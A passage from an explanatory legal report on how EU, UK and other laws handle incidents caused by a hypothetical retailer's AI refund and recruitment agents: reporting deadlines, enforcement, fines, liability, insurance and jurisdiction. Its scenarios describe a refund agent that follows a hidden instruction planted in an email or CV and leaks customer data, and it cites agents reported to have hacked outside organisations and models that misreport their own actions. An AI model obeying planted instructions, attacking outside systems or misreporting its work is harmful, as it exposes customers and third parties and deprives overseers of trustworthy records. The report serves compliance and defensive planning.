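The retailer probably has to tell the European and British customers too, without waiting until Friday. An attacker has their addresses and knows what they bought, and can easily use this to write a convincing fake delivery message. Some purchases may also reveal a pregnancy or an illness.

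The leak may not trigger any American reporting deadlines. Names, addresses and order histories generally fall outside the Illinois law. If the parent company is listed, it has to consider whether the leak is material, but 4,000 order histories are unlikely to be material to a company with €4 billion in turnover. The leak could be material if the same weakness had exposed millions of customers.

The AI Act sets no deadline for reporting the leak, and would set none after December 2027. Its duties to report serious incidents apply only to high-risk systems, and a refund agent is not one. The leak might still meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers any AI system and includes breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection.

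### The recruitment agent rejects one ethnic group

Now suppose it is 2028, and the retailer's Dublin subsidiary uses an agent bought from a Dutch provider to recruit in Ireland, France and Germany. The agent falls under the high-risk rules. For three weeks after a model update, it wrongly rejects almost every applicant from one ethnic group.

- **Hour 0, Monday 09:00.** A monthly check shows that the agent has shortlisted 2% of applicants from the group since the update, down from 20%. Rates for other groups have not changed. The retailer has reason to consider the agent a risk.
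- **Hour 2.** The retailer suspends the agent, gives the applications to recruiters, and tells the provider and the authority about the risk.
- **Hour 8, Monday 17:00.** Recruiters have reread 60 of the rejected applications and found 12 candidates who clearly deserved an interview. The retailer has now identified a serious incident, and the draft guidance gives it 24 hours to inform the others.
- **Hour 9.** The retailer reports the incident to the provider, and then to the distributor and the authority.
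- **Hour 33, Tuesday 18:00.** If the provider has not answered, the retailer takes over the formal report.
- **End of Wednesday.** The two-day limit expires if this is a widespread infringement.
- **Day 15.** The general limit for the formal report expires.

Whether the two-day limit applies depends partly on where the applicants live. A widespread infringement includes one that harms the collective interests of people in at least two EU countries other than those where the deployer and provider are based and where the act took place. The French and German applicants would meet that part of the test. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether fair recruitment counts. The retailer and its provider should plan for the two-day limit unless a lawyer concludes that it doesn't apply.

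The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

The GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline probably would not apply, because an unfair ranking need not involve a personal data breach. Such a breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, disclosed or accessed without authority. The deadline would apply if an attacker had caused the rejections by changing applicants' records.

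If the same three weeks happened in December 2026, probably no law in the table would require the retailer to report the discrimination to an authority.

### What the logs must show

Investigators of either incident need to know what the agent read, what it was able to do, and what it did. The payment log in the retailer's specification covers tool calls, the model version and the current instructions. A full reconstruction also requires:

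- the original email or CV file, since a screenshot would not show white text on a white background;
- any memory entries and documents the agent retrieved;
- the model's settings and the agent's permissions at the time;
- the exact content of each request, including search terms, recipients and attachments;
- the time of each step, from clocks that agree, and one case number that links all the records.

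A deployer with poor logs may also have to notify more people than necessary. If the refund agent's log shows only that it "searched orders", the retailer cannot tell which 4,000 customers to warn and might have to treat everyone in the database as a possible victim.

Someone has to preserve the evidence before repairing the agent. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it conducts an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The same rule would apply to a deployer that had taken over the provider's duties. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, changes to settings, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. The retailer should therefore copy the agent's logs, memory and settings before it deletes a planted note or installs the supplier's patch. It can suspend the agent in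 the meantime to stop the harm.

### Why cause is hard to prove

In the Commission's draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Logs do not show what would have happened otherwise. A log may show that the refund agent read a hidden instruction and then sent the file, but the agent could have sent it for another reason. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because models do not reliably report what they have done.

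The retailer can test the alternative by rerunning the case on a copy of the agent that cannot send real emails. A model's outputs vary between runs, so one rerun proves little. If the agent sends the file in 40 of 100 runs with the hidden line and in none of 100 runs without it, the line very probably caused the leak. This test requires the same model version, which a supplier that hosts the model may already have withdrawn.

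The recruitment case is harder because several causes can combine. The update may have given more weight to postcodes, which can correlate with ethnicity, and the retailer may have changed the job description in the same week. Investigators could run the rejected applications through the old and new versions, then change one detail at a time, such as a name or postcode. They would also need to find out what the recruiters did. The causal link is clearest in the Commission's example, where the employer considers only applications that have passed the AI's first check.

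The draft excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use of the system, so a provider might blame the retailer's settings while the retailer blames the update. Neither has to prove the other at fault before reporting, because Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident.

### One reporting point for the EU

The European Commission's pending package on data and cyber rules includes a single online entry point for incident reports. A firm would file one report, and the system would pass it to the authorities that need it, a principle that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six affected laws: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's laws on critical entities and electronic identification. The AI Act is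 not among them, so an employer would still have to report a discriminatory recruitment agent separately.

The proposal would also give firms 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach to the authority, and would require them to report only breaches likely to create a high risk for people, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* by the security company Bright Defense. For NIS2, the proposal would change where a firm sends its report but not which incidents count as significant, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

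None of this is law yet. In its October position, the Council of the EU rejected the single EU entry point in favour of one in each member state, a preference White attributes to differences between national laws. The Council also wants an EU-level information point and more harmonised rules for cross-border notifications, according to The Brussels Times. Under that approach, a company with incidents in several countries might still have to use more than one portal. The Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and two of its committees share responsibility for the file, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

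Under the Commission's proposal, the retailer's EU deadline for the refund leak would move from Friday to Saturday at 13:00. The ICO's deadline would remain on Friday, so the retailer would gain little time. The higher threshold would matter more, because firms would no longer have to report many lesser breaches. It would also leave more to a firm's judgement, when the firm may not yet know what its agent has sent.

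## How are the EU duties enforced, and who is liable for harm?

An incident report can start an investigation, and customers who receive a warning learn that they may have a claim. Under the AI Act, a national authority would usually investigate the retailer, even if the AI Office in Brussels investigates the company that built its agent. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, so they have to sue under other laws, such as data protection, contract, equality, product liability or negligence law.

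### Who supervises whom

Every EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, and these authorities supervise most deployers. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they can investigate, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them, so a rejected applicant could report the retailer's recruitment agent. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must give the company responsible a deadline, normally no more than 15 working days, to correct or withdraw the system. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system from its national market.

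Under Article 74, financial supervisors take this role for high-risk systems that banks and insurers use directly in their financial services. An AI agent that a bank uses to assess credit would therefore have a different supervisor from one that a shop uses to recruit staff.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 75 and made the AI Office the only supervisor for two groups of systems. In the first, the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the first group excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

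This exclusive role covers the providers of those systems. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. For the retailer, this works out as follows:

- A software company built the refund agent on a licensed model, so national authorities supervise both the software company and the retailer.
- If the retailer's office assistant comes from the company that made its model, the AI Office supervises that company, but a national authority still supervises the retailer.
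- If the retailer trained its own general-purpose model and built an agent on it, the AI Office would supervise the retailer in both roles. Few retailers will do this.

Two authorities may therefore examine the same failure. Suppose a retailer uses a recruitment agent built by the maker of the underlying model, and the agent wrongly rejects applicants in Dublin. The AI Office would investigate whether the maker had built the agent properly, while an Irish authority would investigate whether the retailer had supervised it. The Irish authority could ask the AI Office to investigate the maker, but might wait four months to learn whether the Office intended to act.

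If the agent came from an independent software company, the Irish authority would investigate both firms. If it could not get information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever the Office considered relevant.

### Few authorities and no known fines

EU countries had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, but most missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 countries were on the European Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. The Commission marked three of those eight as awaiting final adoption.

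On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries with both required authorities, one for market surveillance and one to oversee the bodies that assess AI products. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one authority, and six had appointed neither. Germany has since joined the first group. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the Bundesnetzagentur took over market surveillance and complaints there on 29 July.

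These counts include authorities that exist in law, whether or not they are ready to investigate. In Denmark, for example, the Future of Life Institute cites a law that designated authorities from August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not named a supervisor. The Commission's list had no Danish entry either. The newspaper may have relied on that list, or the authority may not yet have been accepting complaints.

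A company also has to find the right authority. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the 30 European countries surveyed divide enforcement among existing regulators. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, so the Dublin subsidiary should find out which one covers recruitment before it has an incident to report.

The Commission and the national authorities have had their main enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). No authority appears to have fined a deployer under the Act since then. This is unsurprising, because Article 26 does not apply yet and authorities can act mainly on the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

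The most prominent action concerns model makers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, but the steps reported so far are more modest requests for information about how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests are not findings that anyone broke the law.

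The AI Office may struggle to go further. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

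Data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to firms that use AI, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article from a German consultancy. These authorities have had staff and fining powers for years, and the GDPR already covers both of the retailer's agents.

### The maximum fines

Most of these laws set the maximum fine as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, and the higher figure applies to large companies. The AI Act uses the lower figure for small and medium-sized firms, but the GDPR does not. The table compares the retailer, which turns over €4 billion, with a small firm that turns over €10 million.

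| Breach | General maximum | The retailer | The small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited use | €35 million or 7% | €280 million | €700,000 |
| AI Act: transparency, and Article 26 once it applies | €15 million or 3% | €120 million | €300,000 |
| AI Act: false or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €40 million | €100,000 |
| GDPR: Article 32 security duty | €10 million or 2% | €80 million | €10 million |
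| GDPR: basic principles and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €160 million | €20 million |
| NIS2: "important" organisation, such as an online marketplace | At least €7 million or 1.4% | €56 million | Usually too small to be covered |
| DORA | Set by each country | Not covered | Covered only if it is a financial firm |

For a breach of Article 26, the retailer's maximum fine is €120 million, which is 3% of its turnover, because the higher of that figure and €15 million applies. The small firm's maximum is €300,000, also 3% of its turnover, because the lower figure applies to small firms. The 3% figure exceeds €15 million when turnover is above €500 million.

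The Omnibus extended the lower maximum fines to "small mid-caps", companies just above the size of a medium-sized firm, except for prohibited uses. A small mid-cap with €120 million in turnover would face a fine of at most €3.6 million for breaching Article 26, but up to €35 million for a prohibited use.

Article 99 of the Act lists fines for deployers who breach Articles 26 or 50, but not for those who breach the duties on AI literacy, the fundamental rights assessment or the right to an explanation. Penalties for those breaches depend on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make them comply.

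The GDPR figures for the small firm are theoretical, since every fine must also be proportionate. A security failure can breach both Article 32 and the GDPR's basic principle of confidentiality, so a regulator may apply the higher limit of 4%. The percentages are based on the whole group's turnover, so a leak at the Dublin subsidiary could lead to a fine calculated from the Chicago parent's worldwide sales.

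DORA lets each country set the fines for financial firms. For technology suppliers that the EU has designated as critical, it allows daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with a yearly turnover of €100 billion could pay about €2.7 million a day. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

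### Fines in practice

Fines are usually far below the maximum, and courts sometimes reduce them further. Callers to the German telecoms company 1&1 could obtain a customer's details by giving only the customer's name and date of birth. In 2019 the federal data protection authority fined the company €9.55 million for this weak check. In 2020 a court in Bonn agreed that 1&1 had breached Article 32 but cut the fine to €900,000, partly because the weakness could not have led to a mass leak.

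A retailer could hardly use that argument for an agent that can search every order and email anyone. The court's finding that 1&1 breached its security duty without being hacked is as relevant as the reduction in the fine. A refund agent that discusses an order with anyone who knows the customer's name has much the same weakness.

A court can also annul a fine entirely. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, partly for how it trained its models and for failing to report a data breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Both cases suggest that a company should check the reasoning behind a fine before paying it, but neither shows that courts will excuse weak security.

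When one failure breaches several laws, the authorities have to consider each other's penalties. Article 99 of the AI Act requires an authority to take account, as appropriate, of fines under other laws for the same conduct, but does not require it to deduct them. If Ireland's data protection regulator had already fined the retailer €10 million for unlawful automated rejections, the AI Act authority could still impose its own fine but would have to explain why the total was proportionate.

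Under NIS2, once a data protection authority has fined a company for a personal data breach, the NIS2 authority may not fine it for the same conduct, although it can still order improvements. More generally, the Court of Justice held in its 2022 *bpost* judgment that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws if the rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalties fit the seriousness of the offence.

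Article 99 also lists reasons to reduce a fine, including the security measures a firm had taken, whether it reported the breach itself and what it did to limit the harm. A payment cap, a prompt report and good logs may therefore help reduce the fine if an agent fails.

### Claims over leaked data and unfair rejections

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. The Court of Justice has held that claimants must show harm as well as a breach of the GDPR, but the harm need not be serious, and a well-founded fear that their data will be misused can qualify. To avoid liability, the company must prove that it was in no way responsible for the harm. Showing that a hacker caused the leak is not enough by itself.

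Individual awards are often small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 each for people whose only harm was losing control of data that strangers had collected from Facebook. At that rate, the 2,300 EU customers in the refund agent's leak could together claim €230,000. Claims from a leak of two million records would total €200 million, more than the highest GDPR fine the retailer could face.

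Few people would sue alone for €100, so collective claims matter. Article 110 of the AI Act lets consumer organisations enforce the Act through representative actions, by adding it to the EU's list of laws covered by such actions. An organisation could ask a court to stop a practice that harms many consumers or, where the law provides for it, to order redress. Because these actions protect consumers, they would suit a case about a misleading customer service agent better than one about a recruitment agent.

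Rejected job applicants can rely on equality law. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. A fall in the shortlisting rate from 20% to 2% for one ethnic group would be such a fact. In Ireland, a job applicant can generally receive up to €13,000, so the twelve candidates the agent wrongly rejected might receive up to €156,000 in total.

The rules on leaked data differ outside the EU:

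- **United Kingdom:** each claimant must prove damage or distress. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 judgment in *Lloyd v Google*, this has made mass claims difficult.
- **United States:** claimants in federal court must show a concrete injury. California also allows roughly $100 to $800 per person for leaks of certain data caused by poor security, without proof of loss, but names and order histories alone would not qualify.
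- **South Korea:** a person can claim up to 3 million won (about $2,000) without proving the amount of the loss, unless the company shows that it was not at fault.
- **China:** a company is liable for harm from its handling of personal data unless it proves that it was not at fault.
- **Singapore:** emotional distress can support a claim, but loss of control over data cannot do so by itself.
- **Japan:** after a leak at the education company Benesse, courts awarded individual customers a few thousand yen.

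### When an agent gives a false answer

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said customers could not claim the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

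The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal also found no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$812, including interest and fees.

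The decision does not bind other courts, but most would probably reach the same result for a company that answers questions about its own policies. If the retailer's agent wrongly promised refunds to 5,000 customers who had each paid €89, honouring the promises would cost €445,000.

A more recent Chinese case had the opposite result. An AI assistant gave a user false information about a university, insisted that it was right, and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the user's claim, holding that the assistant could not make a binding promise by itself and that its provider had taken reasonable care. The different facts help reconcile the two rulings. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, while the Chinese assistant answered general questions and invented a promise that nobody would expect its provider to make.

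Mistaken contracts raise a related problem. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to cancel trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew or believed when writing the software, and the programmer had not known of the mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but if a retailer's AI agent sold a coat for €8.90 instead of €89, a court might find it much harder to identify whose knowledge counted.

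A supplier can be liable as well as the deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when more than 100 employers rejected him. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning it acted on their behalf. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and neither frees employers from liability for their own hiring.

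Where no special rule helps, the claimant has to prove negligence, meaning that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. Causation is hard to prove when only the company and its suppliers hold the logs. Courts in England and many American states seldom award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a customer who lost only money would usually do better with a contract or consumer claim.

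### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies through national laws to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.

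The directive also makes these claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of private data. A privacy breach alone does not count as damage. The directive would therefore not help the retailer recover €500 from the maker of its refund agent, or an applicant whom the recruitment agent rejected.

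The directive reaches manufacturers, including makers of defective components, and sometimes importers and distributors. A firm that only uses a finished agent is not on the list. The retailer would become a manufacturer if it:

- built the agent itself, even for its own use;
- sold another company's agent under its own name; or
- substantially modified a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it or put it into service.

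For example, if the retailer sold a home assistant under its own brand, and a hijacked assistant started a fire by overheating a customer's heater, the retailer could be liable for the fire. It could not exclude that liability in its terms of sale. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied on its own.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

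The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive left a gap for people such as rejected applicants, who suffer no physical damage and cannot see how the system works. Equality law and the GDPR partly fill this gap. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, argues that the Commission has neglected AI liability. Uuk also reports that other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act, but these proposals are not law.

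### What a supplier's contract covers

A deployer that has paid a customer or a regulator may try to recover the money from its supplier, but standard software contracts often severely limit how much it can recover. A typical clause caps the supplier's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses.

Suppose the retailer pays €120,000 a year for the refund agent and a leak costs it €1.5 million in investigations, notices and compensation. Under such a cap, it could recover at most €120,000, or 8% of its loss, even if the supplier caused the whole leak. Buyers with bargaining power often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. A cap of five times the yearly fee would let the retailer recover up to €600,000.

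An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. AI suppliers commonly offer one for copyright claims over their models' output, but much less often for losses from prompt injection or wrong payments. Some terms also require the customer to indemnify the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use of the product. The retailer should therefore ask for an indemnity that covers flaws in the supplier's part of the system.

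The law limits these clauses. German courts often refuse to enforce broad caps in standard terms, even between companies, and English law requires many standard terms to be reasonable. A cap also does not bind the customers whose data leaked, because they did not sign the contract. Under the GDPR, they can claim full compensation from any company responsible for the damage, and that company can then seek a share from the others. Whether a company may pass on a regulator's fine to its supplier depends on national law.

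The retailer often can't claim against the model maker, because its only contract is with the software company. If the model maker's contract with the software company caps its liability at a few thousand euros, most of the loss falls on whichever of the two smaller firms can pay.

### Insurance

Insurance may not cover the losses that a deployer's supplier does not, because insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

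Even without an exclusion, a company's insurance policies may not cover an agent's mistake. A cyber policy usually pays for the response to a data leak, but it may require a security failure, and an ordinary mistake is not one. A crime policy may cover theft by someone who broke into the company's systems. If a fraudster's email gets the refund agent to pay out €500, the insurer could object that nobody broke in and that an authorised system made the payment. Similar disputes have arisen over employees whom fraudsters tricked into sending money.

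Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and newer firms offer cover that depends on tests of the system. Before it launches an agent, the retailer should ask its broker in writing about cover for a leak, a wrongful payment without a break-in, and a discrimination claim. It should not count on cover for regulatory fines, because many countries do not allow companies to insure against them.

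### Who should bear the loss?

The main argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls what the agent is permitted to do. A model maker with millions of users cannot know whether one retailer's agent can search every order and email anyone. The retailer knows this and could separate email from the order database for perhaps €20,000 a year, but it would have less reason to spend that money if it could pass every loss to the model maker. The retailer also profits from the agent and is the only company the customer has dealt with.

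Model makers control flaws that no deployer can fix, such as a tendency to follow hidden instructions, and the same flaw may affect thousands of deployers at once. If contracts cap the maker's liability at a small sum, the maker pays for little of the harm that better training would have prevented. Rossini's criticism of the liability gaps for model developers is strongest in such cases. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum takes a middle position, arguing in Gao's report that application suppliers and the makers of the core technology share responsibility.

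Strict liability for model makers would also have drawbacks. Model makers might raise prices or forbid useful tasks, and a developer who publishes a free model cannot monitor what people connect to it. A small software company between the model maker and the retailer has a similar problem, since it controls neither the model nor the retailer's settings.

It would be sensible for the company that could have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost to pay for it. If a payment limit or a narrower database permission would have stopped the loss, the retailer should pay. If a model update changed how the recruitment agent ranked one ethnic group and the maker gave no warning, the retailer's suppliers should pay, at least for losses from the period before the retailer's checks could have caught the change. Customers and applicants should not have to work out which company is responsible. They could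 claim from the retailer, which would then recover a share from its suppliers, as the GDPR already allows for data leaks.

That division of liability works only if the retailer can prove what happened inside the supplier's system and the contract does not cap the retailer's claim at a fraction of the loss. The AI Liability Directive would have helped injured people obtain evidence for their claims, but it would not have removed caps in contracts between companies. A narrower reform could stop a supplier from relying on a cap when it knew of a serious flaw and did not disclose it. Suppliers would then have a reason to warn deployers early, and deployers would still be liable for harm resulting from the permissions they chose.

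## Which laws apply to a firm that operates in several countries?

Suppose the retailer's Chicago parent buys both agents, sets their permissions and runs them on its own servers for the whole group. The Dublin subsidiary sells to customers in the EU and employs the staff there. The parent sells directly to customers in the United Kingdom and Singapore but has no office in either country.

Some laws apply because of where a company is established, and others because of where its customers live or where someone uses an agent's output. The location of the servers has very little effect on which laws apply.

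### The AI Act's two tests

Article 2 of the AI Act covers deployers that are established or located in the Union. It also covers deployers elsewhere if the output of their system "is used in the Union".

The first test depends only on where the company is based. If the Dublin subsidiary uses the recruitment agent to fill a post in Singapore, it will have the Act's high-risk duties from December 2027, even if none of the applicants are in the EU.

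The second test stops companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, which explains the test, describes a company in the Union that hires a foreign company for work involving a high-risk system. The foreign company processes data from the Union and sends back the output, but nobody uses the system itself in the EU. The Chicago parent does much the same when it ranks applicants for Dublin.

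A ranking that a Dublin recruiter opens is clearly output used in the Union, and so is an email to a customer in Cork. A refund to an Irish bank account is less obvious, but the parent could hardly argue that it involves no output. Although ordinary payment software moves the money, it carries out the agent's decision, and decisions count as outputs under the Act.

The Act is less clear about how far the deployer must have foreseen the use. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the Union, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. The European Commission takes a position close to the recital's in its July guidelines on transparency. Under those guidelines, a foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that people will use the output in the Union, but not if the output arrives through channels it could not foresee or control. One reply to an American customer on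 holiday in Rome would probably not bring the parent under the Act, but daily replies to Irish customers would.

Those guidelines concern the transparency duties. The Commission will probably interpret Article 2 the same way for high-risk systems, because the same wording applies to the whole Act, but it has not yet confirmed this.

Two cases remain unclear:

- A woman in Galway applies for a job in Chicago, and a Chicago recruiter reads the agent's ranking. The recruiter uses the output in the United States, but the recital also aims to protect people in the Union.
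- An agent in Chicago changes a stock figure, and a separate program then raises prices on the Irish website. The agent's output has an effect in the Union, but arguably nobody there has used it.

### Which company is the deployer?

The Act defines a deployer as a single person or body, so a corporate group cannot be one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a company has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. The July guidelines add that authority does not require technical control and that the same test applies within corporate groups, so running the servers does not in itself make Chicago the deployer.

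If Dublin's managers decide that the agent will rank their applicants and tell recruiters how to use the results, Dublin is a deployer, even if it cannot change the agent's settings. Chicago might then be only a contractor that operates the agent on Dublin's behalf. If Chicago makes all these decisions and sends Dublin only a shortlist, Chicago is the deployer under the output test. The Commission does not regard a company as a deployer if it orders an advertisement from an agency without deciding how the agency uses AI, and Dublin would be in a similar position.

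Both companies will probably make some of the decisions. The Chicago company chooses the product and its permissions, while the Dublin company chooses the vacancies and acts on the rankings. The Act's definition of a deployer does not rule out there being two, but the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule that joint controllers must agree how to divide their responsibilities.

The group should still write such an agreement. The Dublin company could inform staff and applicants, appoint the people who oversee the agent, and decide when to suspend it. The Chicago company could keep the logs, give the Dublin company access to them, and carry out any suspension within an hour. The agreement would not change who the legal deployer is, but it would reduce the risk that each company assumes the other is monitoring the agent.

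If Chicago builds the recruitment agent itself and supplies it to Dublin under its own name, it also becomes the provider and would need an authorised representative in the EU once the high-risk rules apply. A provider also has to consider the group's structure when it designs the refund agent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), an agent that deals with people must disclose on whose behalf it is acting, so the group has to decide whether the refund agent writes for Dublin or for Chicago.

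### The Irish authorities

The AI Act applies directly in Ireland, so Ireland's own AI statute adds no duties for deployers. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026), explains that the statute supplies the authorities, procedures and penalties. For the recruitment agent, the Irish authority is the Workplace Relations Commission, which already hears employment disputes.

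Most of that statute took effect on 31 July 2026. Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the statute lets officers enter and search premises and seize documents. However, the Workplace Relations Commission's *WRC Role under EU AI Act* explains that the commission's own supervision and enforcement powers will come from further legislation. This delay matters little for Article 26, which does not apply until December 2027, but it matters more for the ban on inferring workers' emotions, which already applies.

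A rejected applicant may need to file two complaints. The commission can examine a discrimination claim under existing equality law and award compensation. A complaint under the AI Act can lead the commission to investigate the employer's system, but does not result in compensation for the applicant.

For the refund agent, the Data Protection Commission and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission are more likely to be the relevant authorities. Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies* lists both among the 15 authorities. The AI Act has no lead-authority system for deployers, so if the firm recruits from Dublin in France and Germany, authorities there could investigate as well.

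### The GDPR and NIS2

The GDPR applies when a company processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It therefore covers the refund agent's work for Dublin's customers, even though the agent runs in Chicago. The regulation also covers a company without an EU establishment if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Prices in euros and delivery to Cork would be strong evidence of an offer, but a website that people in the EU can merely open is not enough.

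The Chicago entity is probably a controller, because it decides how the agent uses customers' data. The Dublin entity is probably a joint controller, because the agent handles refunds for the Dublin entity's own sales.

Because of this central control, the group could lose the ability to deal with one lead data protection authority for its cross-border processing, as companies with a main establishment in the EU normally do. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about the processing and has the power to carry them out. If all those decisions come from Chicago, there is no lead authority. A leak affecting customers in 20 EU countries could then lead to 20 investigations, and a single report to the Irish authority might not be enough. To keep a lead authority, the group would have to move real decisions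 to Dublin and be able to prove it.

NIS2 would matter only if the retailer ran an online marketplace. Companies under NIS2 generally answer to the country where they are established, but marketplaces and some other digital businesses answer to the country of their main establishment. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the test in three steps:

1. The main establishment is in the EU country where the company mainly takes its decisions on cybersecurity.
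2. If no such country can be identified, it is where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations.
3. If that is also unclear, it is where the company has the most employees in the EU.

Under Article 26 of the directive, *Jurisdiction and territoriality*, the second step also applies when a company takes its decisions outside the Union. If the group ran the marketplace from Dublin but handled all its security in Chicago, the third step would still place it under Irish jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the same arrangement would leave the group without a lead authority.

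Applying Irish law to the retailer is awkward because Ireland had no NIS2 law when the Commission took it to the Court of Justice in July, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). The court can fine Ireland for the delay, but a fine would not give an Irish regulator powers over the retailer.

The test also applies to each company separately. Bird & Bird's *NIS2* reports that Italy's cybersecurity authority has confirmed this for companies within a group. An Italian subsidiary with its own marketplace would therefore fall under Italian jurisdiction, even if another group company made every security decision. Gian Marco Rinaldi, the lawyer who wrote the article, accepts this reading of the directive but criticises the result because subsidiaries have to justify decisions they often did not make.

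The EU's two other cybersecurity laws have simpler tests. DORA covers financial firms regulated in the EU, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products sold there, wherever the manufacturer is based.

### Outside the EU

The table shows how the main laws elsewhere reach a foreign company and what this means for the Chicago parent.

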